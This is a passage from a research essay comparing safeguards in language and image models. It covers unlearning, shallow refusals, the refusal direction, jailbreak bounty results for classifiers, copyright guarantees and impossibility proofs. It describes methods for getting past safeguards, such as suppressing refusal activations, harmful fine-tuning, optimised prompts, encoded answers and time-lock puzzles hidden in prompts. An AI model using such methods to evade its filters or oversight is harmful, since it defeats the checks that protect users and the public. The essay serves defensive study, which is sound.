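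Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to defeat the classifier, from 20 to 44 minutes by hand and from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool. It made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The classifier without adversarial training and the final classifier each missed two of 2,447 injurious snippets, a rate of 0.08%, although with so few misses the true rate could be as high as about 0.26%. Counting the harmless snippets that also passed, about one accepted snippet in 37,000 contained an injury.

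Redwood's team later concluded that it had fallen well short of its aim and that its first announcement had been too positive. Random samples still contained injuries, and some failures were blatant. Using the tool, one researcher took about 40 minutes to write a passage with an explicitly violent death that the classifier scored at 0.10%, below the threshold. Most of the protection seems to have come from the strict threshold. At the usual threshold of 50%, the classifier would have passed more than 99% of the tool-assisted examples held back from training.

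The team also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style instead of injuries in general. The same suspicion applies to image models trained against one kind of attack. Redwood did not think the project proved that the approach fails, because the researchers had rarely updated the classifier during the attacks and most of the contractors' examples were borderline.

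### Making a model forget Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) changed the language model itself to try to make Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, write as if it had never trained on the Harry Potter books. The obvious method, penalising the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books, also damages its general abilities, because most of those words have little to do with Harry Potter. For example, a penalty for correctly completing "My name is Harry" also makes the model worse at completing ordinary introductions. And a model that learns not to name Ron as Harry's best friend may name Hermione instead.

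The model therefore needed a plausible alternative for each word. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books, with a generic replacement for each, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". Eldan and Russinovich also trained a copy of the model further on the books, to find out which words the books make more likely. Let *v*b be the original model's scores for every possible next token after the text with generic replacements, and *v*r the further-trained copy's scores after the real text. The new target scores are

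$$v_{\text{generic}}=v_b-\alpha\,\max(0,\;v_r-v_b)$$

with *α* set to 5. This resembles ESD's formula for images, since both start from a prediction without the target and subtract a multiple of what the target adds. The generic expressions act as replacement concepts. Fine-tuning then taught the model to continue the real text with the highest-scoring generic token. It took about one hour of graphics-processor time, compared with more than 184,000 hours for the original training.

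A familiarity score measured how much the model's completions of 300 prompts revealed about the Harry Potter books. It fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general tests fell only slightly. When asked who Harry Potter is, the model described a British actor, writer and director. Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks, such as Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools, and released the model so that others could look for more.

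Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, found much more. They suspected that the familiarity score favoured this method, because a high score requires terms from the books and the model had been trained to avoid them. On trivia questions, the edited model did about as well as the original, and slightly better when the questions required a short answer. Lynch and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the answers to yes-or-no style questions from the models' internal activations. On easy questions, the classifiers worked equally well for both models.

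The edit did have some lasting effect. The edited model's familiarity with Harry Potter stayed below the original's in every test, including tests in Spanish and Russian, and was lower than when the researchers told the original model to act as if it knew nothing about the series. But familiarity rose when the prompt included the first lines of the first book, and it came close to the original level after fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series. The edit also made the model worse at related subjects, such as English mythology. It was therefore both too narrow and too broad, like many edits that erase characters from image models.

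The 8,000 sentences used for fine-tuning may have taught the model about Harry Potter again, a weakness that also affects the image experiments. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025), a study of four forgetting methods, includes a useful control: a model that was not trained on the books.

### Recovering facts without teaching them

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided the problem with a different design. They start from a strict definition of removal. If a forgetting method has removed the year in which some organisation was founded, the final weights should not have been predictably different if the year had been different. With *θ* for the trained weights, *U* for the forgetting method and *Y* for the answer, this means

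$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big)=0$$

where *I* is the mutual information, a measure of how much the weights reveal about the answer.

No one can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied an unlearning method to all of the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. The retraining data doesn't include the held-out answers, so if the model gets them right far more often than it would by guessing, its weights must still have contained them after the unlearning.

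Researchers tested three methods for removing facts from Llama 3 8B. One trains the model to do badly on the facts while preserving its performance on other text. Another, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activations on the subject, and the third trains the model on wrong answers. After retraining, the models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

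The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model that guesses among four answers is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 70%, for example, recovering 88% of that would mean a score of about 62%, which is still 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

The results differed for invented birthdays that the model had learned only through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, which may be little better than guessing. Testing a forgetting method on invented facts taught through fine-tuning can therefore make it look more secure than it would be on knowledge from the original training.

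A similar test could settle some of the disputes about image models. A developer could erase a hundred characters, retrain the model on eighty of them, and check whether the other twenty came back. In existing experiments on harmless fine-tuning, researchers trained on subjects they had not erased. The test would be harder to interpret than Deeb and Roger's, however, because characters share features with each other and unrelated years don't.

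The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model edited to forget knowledge. Changing the model's internal activations raised its score on a biology test to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the edit. They concluded that forgetting methods are not meaningfully more robust than training a model to refuse, because both mostly hide knowledge.

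### The first few words of a refusal

Developers use example conversations and rewards for preferred answers to train chatbots to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time.

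Those openings have a large effect even on models without safety training. Llama-2's base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues made its answers start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Google's Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. A model that has only learned to start with "I cannot" can therefore look nearly as safe as one with full safety training.

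To check whether chatbots rely on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues took written harmful answers and compared the predictions of trained and base models at every position *k*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\big\Vert\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big)$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*<*k* is the answer up to that position, and *π* gives each model's probabilities for the next token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer has begun, the trained model tends to continue it much as the base model would. With longer harmful openings, the share of answers that continued harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%.

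Lu and colleagues found something similar in image models. In their completion test, erased models often finished a target that the original model had begun. In both cases, the training mainly affects how an output starts.

Qi and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for language models. People who write example answers don't usually comply for a paragraph and then refuse. When a model learns from rewards on its own answers, it soon refuses from the start, so it rarely produces the half-finished harmful answers that training would need to correct.

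Refusals this shallow are easy to remove. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. Qi and colleagues report from earlier experiments that training on harmless data can weaken refusal too.

Training can also make refusal extend past the first tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that began harmfully and then changed to a refusal, it became more robust to several common attacks. They also reduced the damage from fine-tuning by limiting how much it could change the first tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method.

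### Refusal inside the model

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the internal activations of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a direction. When they suppressed that direction, the models stopped refusing many harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga.

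The size of the effect depended on the model and its instructions. On one benchmark, suppressing the direction let 79% of harmful requests through on Qwen 7B. On Llama-2 7B, it let through only 23% with the developer's default safety instructions, but 80% without them. Anyone who runs an open model can leave the instructions out, so the higher figure is the relevant one for open models.

A single direction is probably too simple an explanation of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for eleven kinds of refusal, but steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions controlling refusal.

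*Minionese* also cites Zhao and colleagues, who separated a model's internal signal that a request is harmful from its signal to refuse. A model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the harm signal became clearer as a harmful answer went on, even though refusal tends to fade after the first tokens. A separate filter can read this signal, although the signal alone doesn't make the model stop.

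### Testing the defences

Many published defences for language models are weaker than their original evaluations suggested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve, including prompt-based defences, which add protective instructions, and training-based ones such as circuit breaking. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The more than 500 participants in a contest also found successful attacks in every scenario. Many of the low attack success rates reported for image erasure methods would probably rise too if attackers had as much time and freedom.

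Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers faced a more demanding test from the start. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote lists of permitted and forbidden subjects in plain language and had a language model generate examples from them to train the classifiers. One classifier checks the request, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

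Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, which they define as approaches that reliably get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a forbidden field. They invited 405 people to attack an early version of their defense and offered up to $15,000 for success. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No one got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model gives, and no one got more than six with a similar level of detail, although attackers did extract some harmful information.

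That early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. A later one raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points but used 23.7% more computation. In automated tests, it refused over 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that still worked because the classifiers judged requests and answers separately. The paper's new classifier evaluates each answer together with the conversation. To save compute, a very lightweight classifier first uses the model's internal activations to select which conversations need a closer look. The table counts serious failures, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

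| System | Attack attempts | Serious failures | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Answers judged in context | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system needed 3.5% of the extra computation that the previous generation did. Its improvement in robustness is less certain. At the previous generation's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation also assumes the attempts are independent, which they aren't.

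No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. No one in the reward programme had found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Everyone who wrote the paper works at Anthropic, which sells the protected models, so tests by outsiders are especially important.

### Defences in use

The main outside tester is the British government's AI Security Institute. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that its team could jailbreak every leading model it tested. Jailbreaks took about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. For some models, the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system and a 40-fold difference in expert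 effort between two models released six months apart.

The attacks have also improved. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

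Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1, a model with stronger hacking abilities than its predecessor. This claim is narrower than "no jailbreaks" and depends on how Anthropic grades severity, for which it has published a draft scale. Anthropic also said that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless uses because it had chosen a wide safety margin.

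People can disagree about whether a failure has happened. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It would usually be easier to settle whether an output shows Mario.

### How the failures compare with those of image models

Paraphrase gets past narrow defences in both fields. A description of Mario can get past a block on his name, and trivia questions got past the Harry Potter edit. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the edited model also gave facts about Harry Potter when asked in Russian. Lynch and colleagues' translated tests were more favourable to the edit, so it seems to have carried over to other languages only partly.

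Optimised inputs also recover hidden knowledge in both fields. In *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024), an attack with optimised embeddings made the Harry Potter model name Ron and Hermione as Harry's best friends and Sirius Black as his godfather. This is the text version of concept inversion, but it may be better evidence. The recovered answers open with words such as "Certainly" and "Absolutely", which suggests that the embeddings were optimised only to produce a cooperative opening, in which case the names must have come from the model.

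Fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back removed content in both image and language models, though how much returns depends on the unlearning method. Erased celebrities reappeared after image models were trained on other people, and *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found that retraining on harmless data restored dangerous knowledge in language models. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that some methods hold up better when the new training data cover the forgotten subject, and others when the data are unrelated. A developer who tests only one of these cases could choose the wrong method.

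Filters look stronger than changes to the weights in both fields, at least for hosted services. Espresso did better than erasure in Das and colleagues' experiments, and Anthropic's classifiers stopped many attacks that the model alone didn't. Combining two classifiers helped more when one used the model's internal activations, because their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers. Anyone with the weights can run the model without a filter, which may be one reason Davies found open models about 15 times easier to jailbreak.

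Text is harder to filter than images in one respect, because a harmful answer can be encoded and the user can decode it later, whereas a picture of Mario is only useful if people can recognize him. But such disguises also make the model perform worse. Two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues examined reduced a model's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

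### Where the comparison breaks down

A language model can apply a rule written in words, unlike the image models that Sarna and colleagues told to be original. Anthropic can describe a new forbidden subject and generate training examples from the description, without collecting every possible violation. A capable language model can also recognise cases that nobody listed. Redwood's small classifier sometimes failed because it missed that a sentence implied an injury, and larger models should make that mistake less often.

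Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models much more resistant to jailbreaks. In the AI Security Institute's data, scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted them. Davies attributes the improvements in resistance to companies' work on their safeguards. This fits the finding that models can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

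The forbidden class is also much wider in text. Eldan and Russinovich expected non-fiction to be harder to forget than Harry Potter, because it has fewer distinctive names and more general ideas. A model may also be able to infer a missing fact from the facts that remain. Deeb and Roger deliberately left such facts out of their test, which also cannot measure whether a model has lost a skill, such as programming. The *Deep Ignorance* experiment kept a narrow field of biology out of its models, but only by filtering the training data.

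Forbidden requests can also be hard to distinguish from legitimate ones. SecurityBrief UK describes how Anthropic sorts requests about computer security into four groups, from prohibited to benign. Fable 5 blocks requests that are more obviously malicious, but also penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems. A classifier often can't determine from the text whether the person has permission to attack them. An image service has a similar problem with licensed pictures of Mario, but it can identify the character before checking the licence.

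A partial answer can also do harm, because half of a dangerous procedure may be the half that someone lacks. Half of Mario's face may be enough to recognise him, but it doesn't help anyone draw other pictures. Anthropic's tests count a serious failure only when an attack gets reasonably detailed answers to most of the questions, so a system could pass while still giving some useful help.

Sharma and colleagues chose that standard because a non-expert would need reliable answers to many questions. Suppose a task requires eight answers, and each attempt at one has an independent 50% chance of success. The chance of getting all eight is about 0.4% with one attempt at each. With five attempts at each, it rises to about 78%, but only if the person can tell which answers are correct. A non-expert often can't, although anyone can tell whether an image model has drawn Mario. An expert may be able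 to check the answers and may need only one.

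## Can anything be guaranteed?

A service could guarantee that it never delivers a picture of Mario by having people inspect a fixed collection of pictures and letting the model only choose among them. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the equivalent for text. The provider approves a small set of templates, such as a standard summary of a meeting request, and a language model picks the one that fits best. The guarantee holds because someone can check every template, but the system also withholds many safe answers. An image service that worked this way would retrieve existing pictures instead of generating new ones.

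A less restrictive service could generate pictures freely and discard any that a fixed detector flags. It could then guarantee that no delivered picture triggers the detector, but not that none shows Mario, because the detector could miss some. Espresso's certificate doesn't rule out such misses, since it covers only small changes to pictures that the filter already catches.

The size of the gap depends on what the service does after a flag. Suppose a prompt makes the model draw Mario 99% of the time, and the detector misses 4% of Marios and never raises a false alarm. If the service refuses the request after a flag, the user gets Mario about 4% of the time. If it instead keeps generating until a picture passes, the share of delivered pictures that show him is

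$$\frac{0.99\times0.04}{0.99\times0.04+0.01}\approx 80\%$$

The retries amount to a search for pictures of Mario that the detector can't recognise.

### Staying close to a model that never saw the work

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, propose a guarantee that needs no detector. For each protected work *C*, let safe*C* be a model trained without access to *C*. A model *p* is *k*-near access-free if, for every prompt *x* and every protected work *C*,

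$$\max_y\;\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)}\le k$$

This means that no output *y* is more than 2ᵏ times as likely under *p* as under the safe model. Adding up the probabilities of all the outputs in any set *E*, such as all pictures substantially similar to *C*, gives

$$p(E\mid x)\le 2^k\cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(E\mid x)$$

If *k* is 10 and the safe model would produce a copy once in a billion pictures, *p* produces one at most 1,024 times in a billion, or about once in a million. The inequality holds for any definition of a copy, so the developer doesn't have to choose a definition before training.

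To build such a model, Vyas and colleagues split the training data so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\min\{q_1(y\mid x),\,q_2(y\mid x)\}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z* rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose that half of *q*₁'s pictures are copies of one protected photograph, half of *q*₂'s are copies of another, and the two models otherwise agree. Each photograph has a probability of zero under one of the models, so the minimum removes both. What remains adds up to one half, so *Z* is 1/2 and *k* is 1.

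Calculating the probability of a finished picture under a diffusion model is hard, so the image experiment used a variant. The researchers generated pictures with a model trained on all the data and discarded any whose denoising path was more than 2ᵏ times as likely under that model as under either half-model. The training data was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images, with enough added copies of two pictures to make up about 2% of the total. With *k* at 500, the method discarded 3.5% of the pictures, and none of 2,000 samples from the resulting model was a copy. A later paper, *CPR Retrieval Augmented Generation for Copyright Protection* (2024), avoids discarding pictures by blending the predictions of a safe model and a private one during sampling.

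The experiment is better evidence for the method than for the guarantee, because a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ (a 151-digit number) makes the bound informative only for outputs that a safe model would almost never produce. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would reproduce a given CIFAR-10 picture exactly with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the bound for exact copies is still tiny. But far more pictures would count as recognisable copies, and they don't estimate how likely a safe model is to produce one of those.

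### Why a character is harder than a picture

In this framework, *C* is a single work of roughly the same scale as the model's output, not an artist's whole style. A character like Mario is harder to fit in because he appears in thousands of works. If the developer splits the data at random, both halves contain many pictures of Mario and both models learn to draw him. Taking the minimum of their probabilities therefore doesn't remove him. The inequality still holds, and *k* can be close to zero, even though neither model is safe for Mario.

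For a work that appears in *m* training items, Vyas and colleagues split the data into *m* + 1 parts, so at least one part doesn't contain it. With 100,000 pictures of Mario, that could mean training 100,001 models. The developer could instead find every picture of Mario and put them all in one half of the data. But this is as difficult as leaving him out of the training data, and a developer who managed it would already have a model trained without any pictures of him.

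The safe model may also draw something like Mario fairly often if the user describes him well. In the earlier example of a character with 20 design choices, a detailed description gave such a model a 1 in 1,024 chance of a match. With *k* at 10, the upper bound on the chance of a match is 100%, so it doesn't limit how often a match can occur.

Uploads are a more extreme case, since even a safe model can copy Mario from a picture that the user supplies. Vyas and colleagues accept that a text model can likewise copy a protected passage from its prompt, and they compare this to pasting the passage into a word processor. Allowing such copies may be reasonable for copyright, but it doesn't satisfy a rule that the model must never draw Mario. They also say their method doesn't address trademarks.

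### What repeated requests do to the bound

The bound applies to one picture at a time. If each picture has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being a copy, a user who generates a million has a 63% chance of getting at least one copy. An attacker can also search for better prompts between attempts, as Li, Shen and Kawaguchi did in *VA3* (2023) against methods of this kind.

In the attack discussed in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025), repeated attempts raised the success rate from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the target's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% with optimised prompts. Cohen considers the single-attempt rates more damaging, because the guarantee was supposed to make them negligible. However, the attacked version fixed the share of pictures to discard instead of *k*, so the original theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

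Cohen also proves that limiting each output with a small *k* doesn't prevent copying over many requests. The proof uses a contrived model that answers every prompt with a coin toss, slightly biased toward one bit of its training data. A safe model would toss a fair coin, and with *k* at 0.01, the definition lets the biased coin give the correct bit about 50.35% of the time. About 200,000 tosses then reveal the bit with 99.9% confidence, and a user who repeats this for every bit can reconstruct the entire training set.

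Another of Cohen's theorems shows that protection can fail with a single prompt. Suppose *q*₁ has stored a protected picture and always returns it when prompted with the general idea, while *q*₂ has never seen it and would produce it one time in a billion. The minimum of the two probabilities is one in a billion for that picture and zero for everything else. Rescaling raises the picture's probability to 100%. The inequality still holds, because *k* for this prompt is about 30 and 2³⁰ is about a billion, but it doesn't protect the picture.

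The method therefore fails on prompts where the two models share almost no outputs. Vyas and colleagues point out that a small overlap is enough for a useful bound. If the models share only 1% of their probability, *k* is at most about 7. But if a developer put all the pictures of Mario in one half, the overlap would probably be smallest for the prompt "Mario".

### Protecting users who aren't trying to copy

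Cohen's alternative covers everything a user does with the model, including repeated requests. It is named after clean-room design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a specification without seeing the original. A user is *β*-blameless if, for each protected work, their chance of copying it would be at most *β* when using a model trained on neither that work nor anything derived from it. A training method is (*κ*, *β*)-clean if every *β*-blameless user's chance of copying with the real model is at most *κ*.

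Differential privacy provides a way to achieve this. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one training item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^*ε*, apart from a small allowance *δ*. Cohen also requires a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any given protected work. If the dataset draws on *N* protected works, then, leaving out the smaller terms,

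$$\kappa\approx e^{\varepsilon}N\beta$$

With *ε* = 5 and *N* = 200,000, the real risk can be about 30 million times the clean-room risk, *β*. In Cohen's example, Stephen King accepts a one-in-a-billion risk for his next bestseller, while someone writing a wedding toast accepts one in ten. The formula requires a *β* of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for the novel and 3 × 10⁻⁹ for the toast. Cohen gives 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁶, which are too lenient. Cohen conjectures that a careful user can achieve between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, so even the toast writer might not meet the requirement. But the factor of *N* is probably much too pessimistic, because most protected works have nothing in common with what a particular user is making.

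The need for a golden dataset is the main obstacle for characters. If every picture of Mario derives from Nintendo's original design, the dataset can contain only one picture of him, counting fan art. With 1,000 pictures, the factor of e⁵ could apply once for each, giving e⁵⁰⁰⁰. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and that one large enough to train a foundation model is hopeless. A developer could fine-tune an existing model on a smaller golden dataset, but the guarantee would not cover what the model had already learned about Mario.

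The guarantee also doesn't cover users who try to generate Mario, because they might well succeed in the clean room too. It is meant for users who would generate him by accident, and even they can't check whether they are blameless.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

Other researchers have proved that some guarantees are impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, show that making bad behaviour rare doesn't protect a language model against adversarial prompts. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

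$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

A language model assigns probabilities to whole sequences of text, including the prompt, so the prompt works as evidence about which component is writing. On average, each sentence typical of *P*₋ multiplies the odds in its favour by at least e^*β*, where *β* now measures how different the components are. To bring the model's behaviour score within *ε* of the bad component's, an attacker needs a prompt of at most about

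$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)\ \text{sentences}$$

A three-sentence prompt is enough if the bad component's weight, *α*, is only two in a billion, *β* is 10 and *ε* is 0.01. These values of *α* and *β* are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. Having the model write 1,000 answers and choosing the best lengthens the required prompt by less than one sentence, because at that length nearly all the answers come from the bad component.

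The proof assumes that the bad component behaves badly after every prompt and stays distinguishable from the good one however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract such a component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used that instead. Prompts sampled from that copy made Llama 2 13B misbehave after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to the image models that most erasure experiments used. A diffusion model takes the prompt as given and doesn't assign it a probability, so the prompt can't shift the weights of a mixture in this way. The argument would better fit a model that generates text and pictures as one sequence, but even there it would apply only to the model itself. A separate detector could still reject all 1,000 candidate pictures if they all showed Mario.

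Glukhov and colleagues first apply Rice's theorem to filters. The theorem implies that no procedure can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour is permitted. A text filter therefore can't reliably identify every harmful program, although they acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. The theorem doesn't prevent a filter from checking a finished picture for Mario, because a picture isn't a program. It would matter more if a chatbot wrote code that draws pictures. The service could run the code and inspect the result, but the program might draw Mario only on certain dates.

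Their other main theorem concerns disguised answers. Suppose a model can scramble its output in any reversible way, the user may know how to unscramble it, and the filter must treat a scrambled answer the same as the original. Any permitted answer could then be a scrambled version of a forbidden one, so the filter must either forbid everything or allow everything.

This is a serious problem for weapon instructions. For Mario, it depends on the ban's purpose. A scrambled file that looks like static doesn't break a rule against delivering recognisable pictures of him. But if the provider wants to stop users from obtaining such pictures at all, the theorem applies to any model that can do the scrambling. An ordinary diffusion model can't encrypt a picture on request, but a chatbot that can run code on its own pictures could.

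Glukhov and colleagues also describe attacks that assemble a forbidden output from permitted parts, such as malware from several harmless functions. A user could similarly ask for separate pictures of a red cap, a moustache and blue overalls, then combine them in an image editor. The service would not have delivered a picture of Mario, and the user would have needed to know what he looks like.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some models can't be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers. One design asks for

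$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two secret primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row, while the maker of the puzzle can use the primes to shorten the calculation. With *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the answer is 16. A solver needs ten squarings, but the maker can reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 4 and needs only two. Real puzzles use far larger primes.

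The attacker encrypts a forbidden request with the puzzle's solution, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the apparently random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model recovers them, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. Ball and colleagues extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts, under a further assumption about watermarks that survive editing.

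But the researchers designed the model in this proof to look for hidden puzzles, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. The theorem establishes that no prompt filter can protect every possible model, but a filter might still protect a particular image generator. A service can also avoid the problem by checking the picture after the model generates it.

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about output filters, but it applies when the harm is hidden from the filter. In their construction, an answer is harmful if it contains a puzzle that neither the model nor the filter can solve. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine. Mario is close to that easy case, because people recognise him at a glance. But none of these theorems shows that a particular detector recognises him as well as people do. A developer has to test that, and after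 *n* pictures without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*.
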